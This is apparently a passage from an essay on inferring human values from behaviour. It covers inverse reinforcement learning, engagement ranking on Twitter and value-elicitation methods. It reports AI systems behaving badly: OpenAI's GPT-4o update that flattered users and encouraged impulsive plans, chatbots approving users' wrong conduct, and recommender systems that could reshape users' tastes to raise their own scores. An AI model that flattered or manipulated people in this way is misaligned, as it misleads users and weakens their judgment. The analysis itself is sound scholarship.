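A longer record does not help distinguish the three accounts. After ten thousand lunches, an analyst would know the share to within about a percentage point, but all three accounts would still predict it equally well. Bayes's rule updates the odds between two accounts by multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities the accounts gave the data, and here that ratio is exactly 1. An analyst who began by thinking temptation a quarter as likely as plain liking will still think so at the end.

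A different positive value of β does less harm. With β = 2 the doughnut is still better, but by a half instead of by 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that assuming the wrong level of noise only rescales the reward. The scale does matter, however, if someone adds up rewards across people, because a steady chooser will then seem to care more than an erratic one.

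Suppose the analyst now has the worker order on a form the day before, when no doughnut is in sight and the temptation falls to zero. The temptation account then predicts that he will choose the doughnut only 27 per cent of the time, while the other two still predict 73. If he does choose it 27 per cent of the time, plain liking alone becomes a doubtful explanation. But someone could still argue that a doughnut is worth more to him when it is warm and in front of him, and that the form records a poor guess about what he will want the next day. Bernheim and Rangel met the same conflict between early and late choices, and they could not settle it from the choices either.

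### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of the doughnut problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. This is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person in more situations cannot help identify the reward function.

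When many explanations fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would work for inferring what people value from what they do, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. The first is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. The second is that he wants to do exactly what he does at each moment and always succeeds. The third is that he wants to avoid exactly what he does and always fails.

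These absurd explanations are short because every explanation that fits must contain the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function produces what the person does, and this takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, and each absurd one is that description plus a line or two. Suppose someone finds a compact true account of the office worker, including his hunger, his hopes for his health and his weakness at the counter. Each absurd explanation can generate his behaviour from that account and then relabel the result, so it is at most slightly longer, however short the true account is.

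Reversing the signs adds even less complexity. If a planner and a reward function fit the worker's behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. This second pair is in the second row of the table, and it is about as simple as the first. A system that adopted it would try to give the worker what he least wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Their example is the finding that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what someone really values would have to specify the size of each such effect, and the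 behaviour does not determine those sizes. People also disagree about what is irrational, and change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and their formal results hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. But the case against simplicity does not depend on the conjecture, since simplicity cannot pick out the true account if its reverse is equally simple.

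One reply is that an observer could look inside the person instead of relying on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging from his confident manner that he has the better hand. A printout of the steps in her reasoning might show which is true. With a real brain, an observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that is a large part of the original problem.

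People do, however, judge one another's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Hardly anyone would object to an analyst who rules out a negative β by assuming that people more often do what they want than the opposite. That assumption rules out the second account of the office worker, but reasonable people disagree about whether the remaining explanation is liking or temptation.

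### Modelling ignorance and impatience

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already written such assumptions down in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They objected to treating every departure from the best choice as random noise. Someone who smokes every day, wishes he could stop and regrets each cigarette is not making random errors. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

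They allowed for two kinds of systematic error. A person may have false beliefs, for example that a closed shop is open. Or he may discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses much of its pull over the first short delay and less over each later one. If the pull of a reward *d* days away is its size divided by 1 + *d*, then $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which has a pull of 55. But $110 in 31 days has a pull of 3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, with 3.23. So he prefers the $110 in advance, but when the thirtieth day comes he will take the $100.

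Evans and colleagues applied this to imaginary people walking through a small grid of streets with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Their model can explain this by supposing that she set out for the café and didn't foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as if she did foresee the temptation. The program works out which combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience would make walks like these probable.

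In one case, a person eats doughnuts on two days out of three and takes the long way round to the café on the other. A model that does not allow for impatience concludes that he prefers doughnuts and treats the third day as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues, which does allow for it, puts the probability that he prefers the café at 59 per cent, because someone who did not care for the café would be unlikely to walk so far to reach it. The model uses the effort he made as evidence, much as Dewey measured how much people prize something by the trouble they take over the means to it.

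They checked such conclusions against people's judgments. In one experiment, 120 participants who knew that the person had gone to the café before rated explanations that mentioned temptation as the most plausible. In another, 71 participants wrote explanations, and most mentioned something that is also included in the model, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open. Another 50 participants judged the man with two days of doughnuts, and 54 per cent thought that he preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

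The last result is also compatible with an even split, so it is weaker than it looks beside the model's 59 per cent. And since the man is imaginary, no one's guesses about his tastes can be checked. In the experiments, the program made roughly the same guesses as strangers did, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard. The program also equates what a person prefers with what he would value if delay made no difference, so Alice's stop at the doughnut shop counts as a lapse by definition. A modeller who thought that wanting something now is part of how much one values it would interpret the same walks differently.

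### What researchers can now identify

Later research has made these limits more precise and found some ways around them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, even with a correct model of choice and unlimited data, behaviour determines a reward function only up to what mathematicians call a potential, which assigns a number Φ to every situation. If we change the reward for each move by adding the new situation's number, discounted for the delay, and subtracting the old one's, the intermediate numbers cancel over a whole sequence of moves. No course of action gains on any other, so the person behaves exactly as before, even though the reward for each step has changed.

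*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an analyst takes the logarithm of the probability of each action and calls it the action's reward. This fits any record of behavior perfectly, but the resulting number is the true reward plus the value of everything the person expects to follow, minus the value of the situation he was already in. If a man in a rainy city carries an umbrella every morning, this method treats carrying an umbrella as rewarding in itself. A system that used this reward to serve him would keep handing him an umbrella after he moved to a desert.

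*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the main failing of inverse reinforcement learning is that it recovers what people prefer but not why. People value some things because they believe those things lead to others. Dewey would have thought these reasons the important part, because appraisal depends on them.

Experiments help with this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that, in the noisy-choice model, an analyst can identify a person's reward by observing someone with that reward in sufficiently different surroundings, or with two different rates of discounting the future. Watching the man with the umbrella in the desert as well would show that he wanted to stay dry. More recently, *Inferring Transferable Rewards* found that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about their own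 objective, the learned reward carries over to new surroundings about as well as their own conduct does. So a system that learns from a mistaken person reproduces much of the mistake elsewhere.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes the best case for learning from choices. It studies people who choose between two options under uncertainty and must trade one kind of error against another. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose chance of having a disease is above 20 per cent. She must count leaving a sick patient untreated as four times as bad as treating a healthy one, because the two risks balance at exactly 20 per cent. If her tests were always certain, she would never face that trade-off, so her decisions would reveal nothing about it. The paper shows that analysts can sometimes recover the exact trade-off even from people who do not choose optimally.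 They recover the weighting that governs her decisions, so if fear of lawsuits makes her treat too many people, the weighting will reflect that fear.

Other results concern wrong models of human error. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the premise that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer most of the questions of psychology, so every usable model is partly false. It gives exact conditions under which the standard models can be false without making the inferred reward wrong. Their *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically, like Alice, generally does not contain enough information to work out even their best course of action, let alone their full reward.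 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard noisy model can explain any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right, and the reward it yields need not be the person's own.

For Dewey, the most important case is that of people who are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that recommends films to someone who is trying out genres. The only assumption is that she learns well, meaning that her average loss from not picking the best genre shrinks towards zero. The system can then find her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she last chose, and its total loss will be at most one unit more than hers. But it cannot be sure of learning anything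 else. If she settles on thrillers, her choices show that she likes them best, but not whether comedies come a close second or a distant last.

To recover how much she likes each genre as well, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume that her choices come to follow the exp(βR) formula. She will then still watch an occasional comedy, and how often she watches each genre shows how much she likes it. The formula therefore supplies information that her choices alone do not. They also assume that there is a fixed reward function from the start, which her estimates approach as she learns. This assumption fits someone tasting unfamiliar fruit reasonably well, but it does not fit Dewey's view of deliberation, because a proof that her estimates approach the true values does not apply if she partly creates those values as she deliberates.

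Two further papers try to correct for errors by the people who supply the feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a person evaluating code misses a security flaw. A system that took the evaluation at face value could learn a reward function that favours flaws. If the system has a correct description of what the evaluator believed he was seeing, it can sometimes recover what he would have wanted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF* proposes varying β between comparisons, so that choices probably affected by bias count for less. Both methods are sensible, but both need information from outside the choices, because somebody has to establish that the evaluator missed a flaw or that a particular comparison deserves less trust.

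### Who decides what counts as a mistake

This is easy with the code, because the evaluator wants safe code and another programmer can demonstrate the flaw. The pharmacist's advice to Lonnie and the customer on the wrong energy tariff are similar cases. The doughnut is harder because nobody can demonstrate that 2 is the right number for temptation. An engineer who enters 2 has decided that part of the doughnut's attraction does not count towards its worth, while one who enters 0 has decided that all of it counts. Leaving the term out has the same effect as entering 0, so the simpler model also contains a judgment.

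Gabriel, writing as a researcher at DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. He considered aligning AI systems with a person's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences, among other options. Revealed preferences attracted engineers because the data are accessible, but he saw practical difficulties. One is degeneracy, meaning that many different sets of preferences can fit the same behavior. Another is that people rarely meet some situations, such as emergencies, and so leave hardly any record of what they would choose in them. He also asked why people's choices should have authority at all. People choose things that harm them because they are ignorant, addicted or impatient. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some simply want others to suffer. People also adapt to their circumstances, and Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation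 that someone who has had little opportunity or hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than those who grew up with more. Dewey had made nearly the same complaint in 1929.

Harsanyi used informed preferences as his standard. Gabriel says that working with them requires a "corrective lens or filter" on observed preferences, and that the approach is then "no longer strictly empiricist". The filter would not exclude spiteful preferences either, since, as Gabriel notes, people can be well informed and reason well yet want to harm themselves or others. Gabriel therefore thinks that a system needs further limits drawn from moral principles, and that the main task is to find fair ways of choosing those principles among people who disagree. An engineer's private choice of a number for temptation is not obviously fair in this sense.

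In the engineers' defence, they can sometimes measure an error where the right answer is not in dispute and then subtract it elsewhere. If two identical doughnuts are on the counter, one at the front and one at the back, and people take the front one far more often, its position has an effect unrelated to the doughnut's worth. The analyst can estimate that effect and remove it from the choice between doughnut and salad. She has to assume that position matters as much between different foods as between identical ones, which she can partly test. The method is less useful for temptation, because no pair of identical lunches differs only in how tempting they are, and the pleasure of looking forward to a doughnut may be one of the good things about it.

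Assigning a probability to each account doesn't solve the engineer's problem either. The record of lunches doesn't change the odds between liking and temptation, so the probabilities she ends with are the ones she put in. Keeping both accounts open is still wiser than committing to one, and it can stop a system from acting rashly.

Mistakes of this kind grow when a system acts on them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and some feature that only correlated with it in the data. Optimizing a system for high scores can then lower the rate at which people accept its results, even though the scores seemed to predict acceptance well beforehand. A lunch service trained on the office worker's record might offer him the doughnut more often, then treat the extra doughnuts he eats as further evidence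 that he likes them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same error with manipulative advertisements, where a system may infer that people love whatever it has induced them to buy.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), drawing on work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, objects to the whole "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible. Dewey would have agreed, but he could still accept the temptation term as a hypothesis to test. If the office worker ate the salad for two weeks, he could notice how he felt at four o'clock, and whether he missed the doughnut or only the walk to the counter. Unlike ten thousand lunch records, these findings would bear on whether the doughnut is worth having.

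The smoker described by Evans and colleagues is in a better position than the office worker because he has already judged his smoking to be a mistake. An engineer who models it that way follows his judgment instead of substituting her own. To do so, she needs to know what he thinks about smoking as well as how much he smokes. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives an everyday example. Someone may watch a programme because he despises it and not want to see another like it, but a recommender system that has only viewing records will treat him as a fan. The paper notes that Sen argued in the 1970s that preferences cannot be inferred from choices alone, and that we also need to know what people find by introspection and say in discussion.

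Asking people what they value helps, but their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. The smoker may call his habit a mistake when his doctor asks and a pleasure when his friends do. The engineer then has to decide which answer is the better guide to his values, and she cannot do that from his answers alone.

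## Systems trained on what people like, and attempts to learn what they endorse

Companies that run social networks and chatbots learn a great deal from what people click, watch and rate. Dewey would class most of this behavior as prizing or habit. To endorse something is to approve of it after thinking about it, and in 1932 Dewey made such approval part of the test of a real good. Researchers have begun to measure how far people's clicks, viewing and ratings differ from what they endorse.

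### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ordered each person's feed by predicted engagement, including how likely the person was to reply to a tweet, repost it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. Like the café owner, the company could see that people had stopped at a tweet but not whether they were glad to have seen it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 regular Twitter users in the United States. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. People choose whom to follow, so the second set roughly shows what their own choices would bring them. Participants read both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated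 the writer's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about people on the other side.

The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. Statisticians often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with recent tweets |
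|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Participants also slightly preferred its tweets overall, so engagement was not a bad guide in general. The exception was politics, where the ranking chose angrier tweets that participants said they wanted less. Some people may enjoy insults but not want to admit it in a survey, and the study cannot rule this out. But participants also said that the ranked tweets made them feel angrier, which might be a sincere reason not to want more of them.

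Wanting to see more such tweets falls well short of a judgment in Dewey's sense. Participants answered yes, no or indifferent about twenty times in a row, moments after reading each tweet. Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on these answers, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their twenty or so. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed.

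Milli and colleagues then changed the rule so that, when a reader wanted two tweets equally, the less hostile one went first. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The improvement came from the researchers' own judgment about what hostility does to people, which the readers' answers did not contain. The study's sample was young and largely Democratic, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that readers would have welcomed.

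### The update that flattered its users

A click is often a reflex, but people who press a thumbs-up button mean to give an opinion. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, collects these opinions and uses them to train its models. The models learn to raise a score that combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them excessively, and it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and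 other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't conclude from its account that the ratings alone caused the flattery. But it also used ratings in a trial before the release. It let a small number of users try the new version, and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but the trial could not easily have exposed the problem, because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If users rate flattering answers highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the trial.

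Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They had spent a long time with earlier versions and knew the company's published rules for model behavior, which discourage flattery. They resemble the connoisseur in Anderson's comparison, and the trial users resemble the novice. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and wrote a week later that this "was the wrong call". It promised that testers' doubts could block future releases even if the numbers look good.

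OpenAI did not dismiss ratings, just as Dewey did not dismiss past likings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is an improvement when people learn more over time. For example, a man who receives bad advice about his rent may thank the chatbot on Monday and regret it by the end of the month.

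### Advice from a chatbot that agrees

Users of the withdrawn update may have liked other things about it besides the flattery. To isolate the flattery, Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments in which some people received approval and others criticism (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). *Science* published an extended version under the same title in March 2026.

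Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what their users have done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts in which the top reply said that they were. Eleven language models from 2025 sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average. In one example from the study, recounted by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if this was all right. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the writer's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

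The Reddit forum's verdicts do not settle who was morally right, and Cheng and colleagues note that they probably reflect American norms. But the experiments that followed do not depend much on whether the forum was right in each case. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Afterwards everyone rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

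| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, after approval compared with criticism | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 points (62% higher) | −1.34 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43% higher) | −1.04 points (21% lower) |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

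Neither the wording of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these effects. In the 2025 experiments, people who received approval also rated the answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Training a model on their ratings would therefore teach it to give approval.

In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no comparison group that received balanced advice or none at all, so the experiment does not show how much of the one-point gap came from approval hardening people and how much from criticism humbling them. It also does not show who was right, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous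 quarrels. Some participants in the first group may have been right and had nothing to apologise for.

The study is more convincing on how the advice affected people's thinking. The approving chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the critical one did, and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. Dewey thought that other people's claims are part of the situation a person has to judge, so advice that leaves them out is worse regardless of who was right. The participants did not notice, and the two groups called their chatbots objective and fair about equally often.

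They gave their ratings minutes after the conversation. A test closer to Dewey's would be to ask the same people a month later whether they had apologised, how the quarrel had ended and what they now thought of the advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest another test: showing people that a chatbot is flattering them and finding out whether they still prefer it. This would show them what their liking depends on, and some would probably like the chatbot less.

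### When a system changes the tastes that score it

Ratings collected after a month have a weakness, since by then the system may have changed the person who gives them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison between the ranked feed and recent tweets. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over the years the ranking influences whom they follow, and the "recent tweets" no longer reflect only their own choices.

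An invented example shows why this matters for any system that aims at a high score. Nora follows both gardeners and angry political commentators. A month of gardening posts is worth 6 to her and a month of angry posts 4. If her feed shows her only angry posts for a month, she acquires a taste for them, and from then on a month of angry posts is worth 9 to her and a month of gardening posts 2. Gardening posts don't change her tastes. The totals for a year depend on which of her tastes we use to score the posts.

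| Tastes used to score the year | Gardening feed | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 72 | 48 |
| Those she has in each month | 72 | 103 |
| Those she has at the end | 72 | 108 |

A system that looks only one month ahead will show Nora gardening, because it scores 6 that month and the angry feed scores 4. A system that maximizes her satisfaction over the whole year, scored month by month, will show her the angry feed, because eleven good months outweigh a poor first one. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a system that can try both feeds on many people like Nora will find that the angry one scores higher over the year. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, therefore guards against advice that people come to regret, but it can also reward a system for changing people until they no longer regret it.

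A system that scored everything by the tastes Nora started with would never help her to acquire a new one. Suppose that the second feed contains string quartets instead of angry posts, and that she finds them dull for a month and then loves them, with exactly the same numbers. The quartets would lose if they were scored by her starting tastes. Because the figures are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only the figures can accept the quartets and reject the angry posts. Micah Carroll, who worked on the Twitter study, also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which makes the general point that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with them.

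This is a harder problem for Dewey than for most economists. Someone who believes that Nora has fixed true preferences can say that the feed distorted them. Dewey cannot object to a change of taste as such, because he thinks upbringing and reflection change people's tastes all the time. He has to say which changes are good. Under his 1932 test, a person considers which wants she is willing to have. Nora can do this before the month of angry posts begins, but afterwards the feed will have partly shaped her answer.

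She can still find out how her new taste arose. If she learns that the feed chose those posts to keep her on the site, she may trust her liking for them less. Learning how a friend introduced her to quartets would probably not make her doubt her liking for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between changes a person would endorse on reflection and changes that come from manipulation or outside pressure. The distinction is useful but will not settle every case, because some people learn how a feed hooked them and stay hooked without complaint.

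How strongly real feeds change people is uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which a different ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured up to three months later. Those experiments changed what some individuals saw while everyone else went on posting as before, so they could not measure what happens when writers learn which posts the ranking promotes and write more of them.

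### Asking people what they attend to

One can help people state and then criticise their values instead of inferring those values from behaviour. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed a procedure for this and used it to decide how a chatbot should answer difficult requests. They tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

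In the first step, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviews the participant. People asked about their values usually reply with goals, rules or slogans, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot then asks what good thing the rule protects, or what the person paid attention to when making a similar choice. If that doesn't work, it asks for a story from their life, or asks about someone they admire and what that person would notice.

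In the second step, the chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of what the person attends to when choosing. Participants can edit the card until it satisfies them. Klingefjord and colleagues want the list to contain only what matters to the person for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that the two of them can talk intimately there, but only being able to talk intimately goes on the card.

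The cards are more exact than the words people usually use for their values. What people call "honesty" becomes at least three cards, about admitting how weak one's evidence is, noticing how the listener might misunderstand, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. People who wanted the chatbot to tell the girl to follow the Bible turned out to care, among other things, about her finding someone with more life experience to talk to, which a person who supports abortion rights could also care about. Altogether 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card, including people who had begun with slogans.

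The third step compares values. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first must either clarify what was important in the second or balance it against something else. To collect these judgments, they had GPT-4 write short stories in which a person moves from the value on one card to the value on another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

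In the last step, the answers become a "moral graph", a network in which each card is a point. An arrow runs from one card to another if a majority agreed that the move was a gain in wisdom, and it is labelled with the context. The trial produced 85 cards and 100 arrows. To find the wisest card in a context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method devised to rank web pages by the links between them.

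Suppose people judge card R wiser than P and Q, and card S wiser than R. If each judgment counted as a vote, R would beat S by two votes to one. PageRank instead adds each card's score to that of the card judged wiser. In a simplified version, every card starts with 1. R receives 1 each from P and Q, for a total of 3, and S receives those 3, for a total of 4. S wins because the people who preferred R to P or Q in effect also supported whatever improves on R.

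The arrows were surprisingly consistent, with only one small loop in which the judgments ran in a circle. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their card had ended up in a fair position. Participants were about as likely to think a card wise for their chosen question when someone had written it for one of the other two questions as when someone had written it for that one (38.3 per cent against 38.2).

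The result about experience bears most directly on who is fit to judge. In 60 conversations about the abortion request, participants said that they had had an abortion or considered one. They most often produced the card "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22 per cent of those conversations. As more judgments came in, this card rose towards the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly when Klingefjord and colleagues simply counted votes. Mill wanted people who had known both of two pleasures to decide between them, and he had to say in advance who those people were. Here the view of participants with experience rose towards the top without anyone giving their answers extra weight. But this is one card on one question, and opponents of abortion might reply that having considered one is not the relevant kind of expertise.

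In this procedure, participants appraise their own reasons and then other people's. They start from choices they have actually made, which ties the cards to experience. But nobody tries out the wiser value and reports how it went. Participants approve of a change in a character invented by GPT-4, which was told to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story may sway people, and hope to replace the invented stories with real accounts of how someone's values changed.

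Researchers could measure the danger by having GPT-4 write each story in both directions, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck offered people the opposite of each rule. If participants also thought a character wiser for moving from S back to R, the arrows would reflect good storytelling. The high fairness ratings are not much reassurance either, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also called a chatbot fair when it had been told to approve of them.

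Dewey would also object to the rule that keeps means off the cards, because he held that people have to judge an end together with its means. If the intimate restaurant is two hours away and the friend has a bad back, a card that mentions only intimacy will lead to the wrong choice. A defender of the procedure could reply that a card is supposed to list what to attend to, and leaves the choice to someone who knows the circumstances. But people revise what they attend to when they run into such problems, and a fifteen-minute interview gives them little chance to do so.

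### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the standards of its role rather than the preferences of the individual user. They start from a point Dewey made in 1915, that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not fundamental. A single scale of reward can still work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. But preferences shift with time and context, so a system that helps someone with everything from tax returns to a divorce cannot treat them as a fixed target. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems should follow the standards of the work they do. They also think everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards, which can differ between systems.

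The pharmacist who met Lonnie shows the appeal of role standards. He might have thought better of her if she had just told him where to buy milk, but her profession's standards required her to mention dehydration. A chatbot that followed the standards of a good adviser would likewise ask about the other person in a quarrel, whether or not this pleased the user. Role standards also remove the incentive in Nora's case, because an editor judged on accuracy and range does not score higher when readers' tastes change.

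Here the people affected by a system appraise its conduct, not the user's wants. Whether experience has tested the resulting standards depends on the role. Doctors and pharmacists have worked under their standards for generations and have revised them after seeing patients come to harm. Dewey wanted people to treat all moral rules this way. The role of an AI assistant is only a few years old, so an agreement about its standards is closer to a first hypothesis.

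The flattering update shows that a standard does little by itself. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged flattery when the company released the update, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. Role standards also leave open whether Lonnie should go home, since they tell an adviser only to inform him honestly and respect his decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might well accept this as a proper limit on what an assistant should decide. They offer their paper as a critical review and a research programme, and don't claim a decisive argument.

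### Richer descriptions of value

Edelman and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, Klingefjord, Lowe and Gabriel, agree that preferences are the wrong target, but think that better AI systems would not be enough. A system can serve the company that runs it perfectly and still harm people if the company's goals conflict with theirs. For example, someone may join a social network for meaningful connection with friends. This becomes engagement in the recommender system, daily active users in the company's metrics and quarterly revenue in the stock market. At each stage, the measure captures less of what the person cared about. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions and AI systems together, which requires a way of describing values that can pass between them without losing what people care about.

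They think that corrected preferences cannot do this. They repeat Gabriel's point that any correction relies on judgments from outside the preferences, and add that correction can only remove preferences. It can discard a choice made under addiction but cannot reveal what the addict cares about.

Written principles, which several AI companies use to train their models, fail for a different reason. Suppose the principle is that a chatbot should be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could be called helpful for supplying the answers, for refusing so that the student learns, or for explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

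As an alternative they propose "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take but not which values anyone should have. They compare this with grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what people say. A model might require that a value be part of living well and not merely a means, that it connect with something people practise, or that it be useful from many points of view. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. When honesty and tact conflict, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. Their main worked example is the cards and arrows of Klingefjord and colleagues.

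If a user expressed an interest in "healthy living", an assistant that used such a model would ask what she cares about in being healthy, rather than treat her interest as an order to improve her blood tests. It might learn that she wants to enjoy moving about. The user would then do most of the appraising, with the assistant's help. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether such help is real moral assistance or subtle manipulation. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

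Edelman and colleagues' comparison with grammar is too modest. They expect a good model to separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, and to leave out "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means. Mill's miser would say that he loves money for its own sake, and whoever designs the model has to decide whether to believe him, much as the engineer had to choose a number for temptation. Edelman and colleagues can answer that they make such decisions openly, where others can dispute them, whereas in a reward function the decisions are hidden in the numbers. That is an advantage, but designers still do some of the appraising before any user has spoken.

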